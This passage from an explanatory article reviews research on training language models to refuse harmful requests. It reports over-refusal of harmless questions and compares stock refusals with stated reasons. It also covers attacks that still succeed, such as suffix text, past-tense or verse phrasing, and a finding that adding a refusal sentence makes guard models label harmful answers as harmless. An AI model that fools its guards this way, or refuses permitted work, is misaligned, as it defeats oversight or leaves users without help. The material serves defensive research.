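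The result depended on using both harmful and harmless requests. With harmless requests alone, the searched splits still produced unsafe answers 31.5 percent of the time. With harmful requests alone, the model refused 46.5 percent of ordinary instructions, up from 3 percent, and 61.4 percent of XSTest's harmless questions. Those figures come from an early, shorter run, but after a longer run the model still refused more than a third of ordinary instructions. Wolf and colleagues attribute the excess refusals to the one-sided data. The frozen copy refuses almost every harmful request, so the model is trained almost entirely on refusals and can match them by refusing everything.

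Every kind of further training also made Llama 3.2 3B refuse more of XSTest's harmless questions, and consistency training on probabilities lowered its accuracy on school maths problems by 7.5 percentage points.

The improvement also extended to some changes in the text itself. Eight random character substitutions had raised OLMo's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5 percent, and after consistency training the rate was at most 1 percent. But training on probabilities made two of three models more vulnerable to an attack that adds text to the end of a request. The only method that helped all three models against that attack was matching the activations at the end of the prompt across all layers.

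None of these tests used paraphrases or verse, which would be harder for consistency training. Two divisions of one text always mean the same thing, so the model should respond to them alike, but a paraphrase may be milder than the original, and the right answer may then be different. The method also copies mistakes. If the frozen copy writes the poem of contempt in request B, consistency training would teach the model to write it for request C as well.

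### Stock refusals and specific reasons

Developers can also change what a model learns to write when it refuses. Kim and Kim found that models refused fewer harmless questions after training on reasons for refusing, without a stock refusal sentence. The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered after each kind of training.

| Training answer to harmful requests | Harmless questions answered |
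|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reason | 55% |
| Reason, then stock refusal at the end | 60% |
| Reason only, without naming the act | 66% |
| Reason only, original wording | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the act | 80% |

A friendly opening with no refusal did almost as much damage as a stock refusal. So part of the problem seems to be that answers to harmful requests all start the same way, whatever the opening says. Varying the refusal or moving it to the end helped, but leaving it out worked better than either.

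Kim and Kim also tested whether a model can come to associate a stock refusal with a particular word. They took 256 harmful requests containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", chose one of these words at a time, and added the stock refusal only to the answers to requests containing it. When they chose "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88 percent when no answer had a stock refusal. Its results for the other words were mostly unchanged.

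The result for "money" is less convincing. The model answered 60 percent of harmless questions about money when no answer had a stock refusal, 36 percent when the answers about money had one, and 42 percent when the stock refusal was attached to any of the other four words instead. Most of the drop therefore didn't depend on the word "money". The remaining gap of 6 points amounts to three of the 50 test questions about money.

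The researchers examined which words most influenced the models in 79 of XSTest's harmless questions. After training with the stock refusal, the most influential words sounded risky in 61 percent of the questions and were informative about the request in only 9 percent. After training on reasons alone, they were informative in 99 percent.

On four tests that include attempts to get past refusals, Llama gave harmful answers about as often after training on reasons alone (20 percent) as after training with stock refusals (21 percent). The approach also worked without further training. When the researchers put a few example answers in the prompt, Llama answered 81 percent of XSTest's harmless questions if the examples gave only reasons, and 52 percent if they also included a refusal sentence.

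These were base models with very little training data, so the numbers won't apply directly to a commercial chatbot. Even the best version failed to fully answer a fifth of the harmless questions.

### Reasoning about rules and judging answers

To give a reason that names the act, a model must work out what the user is asking for. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024 for its reasoning models, has the model do this before it answers. During data collection, a model is given a request along with OpenAI's written rules and reasons about how they apply. A judge model with access to the rules selects the good examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so the model has to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that has access to the rules.

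OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Outside tests of reasoning models were more mixed. OpenAI's o1-preview was still vulnerable to requests phrased in the past tense. Kimi K2 Thinking, from another developer, was still vulnerable to requests written in verse, though less so than the version that doesn't reason first. Reasoning can help with refusal only if it addresses whether the model should comply.

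With safe-completions, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025 alongside GPT-5, training judges the answer instead of the request. The model aims to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules, rather than choosing between full compliance and refusal. In simplified form, the reward is

reward = safety of the answer × helpfulness of the answer.

Suppose a user sends request B, and both scores run from 0 to 1. A poem expressing contempt for the group has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however well written it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. Declining and offering a poem about the group's history might score 1 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.5.

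Judging the answer should make the wording of the request less important. Request C may sound mild, but the contempt has to appear in the poem, where a judge can see it. Judging answers could also have caught Grok's reference to the Munich air disaster, which the user hadn't asked for. It also helps with request D, because a good explanation of a racist slogan is safe even though the request contains ugly words. But the method still can't tell whether the person asking is a novelist or a propagandist.

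OpenAI reported that safe-completions improved both safety and helpfulness, particularly for requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. GPT-5 also did well in the verse study, but that study can't show how much of this came from safe-completions, because OpenAI's models differ from other developers' in many other ways.

### Guards that trust refusal wording

Any method that judges answers depends on the judge, which can also learn superficial rules. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models that label answers as harmful or harmless. They added a short refusal sentence to each of 282 harmful answers, leaving the harmful content unchanged. A guard failed if it labelled the original answer harmful but labelled it harmless when at least one of three refusal sentences was added. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with three sentences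 that weren't refusals.

The table gives the failure rates for five of the guards when the extra sentence came first.

| Guard | Refusal sentence added | Other sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

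WildGuard caught only 67 percent of the harmful answers to begin with, and still caught about 30 percent after the most effective refusal sentence was added. On a second test set, adding a refusal at the end of the answer made WildGuard fail 59 percent of the time. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

The likely cause is the training data. Developers often collect harmless answers from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models with few restrictions. In WildGuard's data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled "harmless". A guard can therefore do well in training by detecting refusal wording, much as a chatbot can by detecting ugly words in requests. The two Nemotron guards were trained on more varied safe answers, including ones that explain a danger or change the subject. This fits their low failure rates,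 but they also differ from the other guards in other ways.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the guards. They searched for the components most responsible for it and switched them off, which disabled between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of each guard's components. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent, and the guards remained about as good at recognising harmful answers and genuine refusals. The repair also worked on a second test set and for refusals in the middle or at the end of an answer. However, GuardReasoner 1B still failed 11.7 percent of the time when the refusal came first.

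This weakness matters for hateful writing because a chatbot can disown a view and then express it anyway, as in OpenAI's recruitment pamphlet example. It also affects how far we can trust tests of the other remedies. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard to choose their training refusals and to measure refusal. Feng and colleagues found that adding a refusal sentence to harmful answers changed WildGuard's verdict from compliance to refusal on 52 percent of them. If the trained Qwen model sometimes apologised and then complied, its measured refusal rate would be too high. Wolf and colleagues judged answers with Llama Guard 3 8B, which has a milder form of the same weakness.

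### From experiments to products

Apart from OpenAI's work, these experiments used open models, most of them small. They identified promising methods, but they don't show how reliably a commercial chatbot refuses hateful requests. A developer's own safety score doesn't show this either if each request was tested in only one wording, because different wordings can draw harmful answers to different requests.

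Over-refusal in a commercial product can also come from its filter. Most of Claude Opus 5's over-refusals on OR-Bench's hard set did, and better refusal training for the model wouldn't prevent these refusals.
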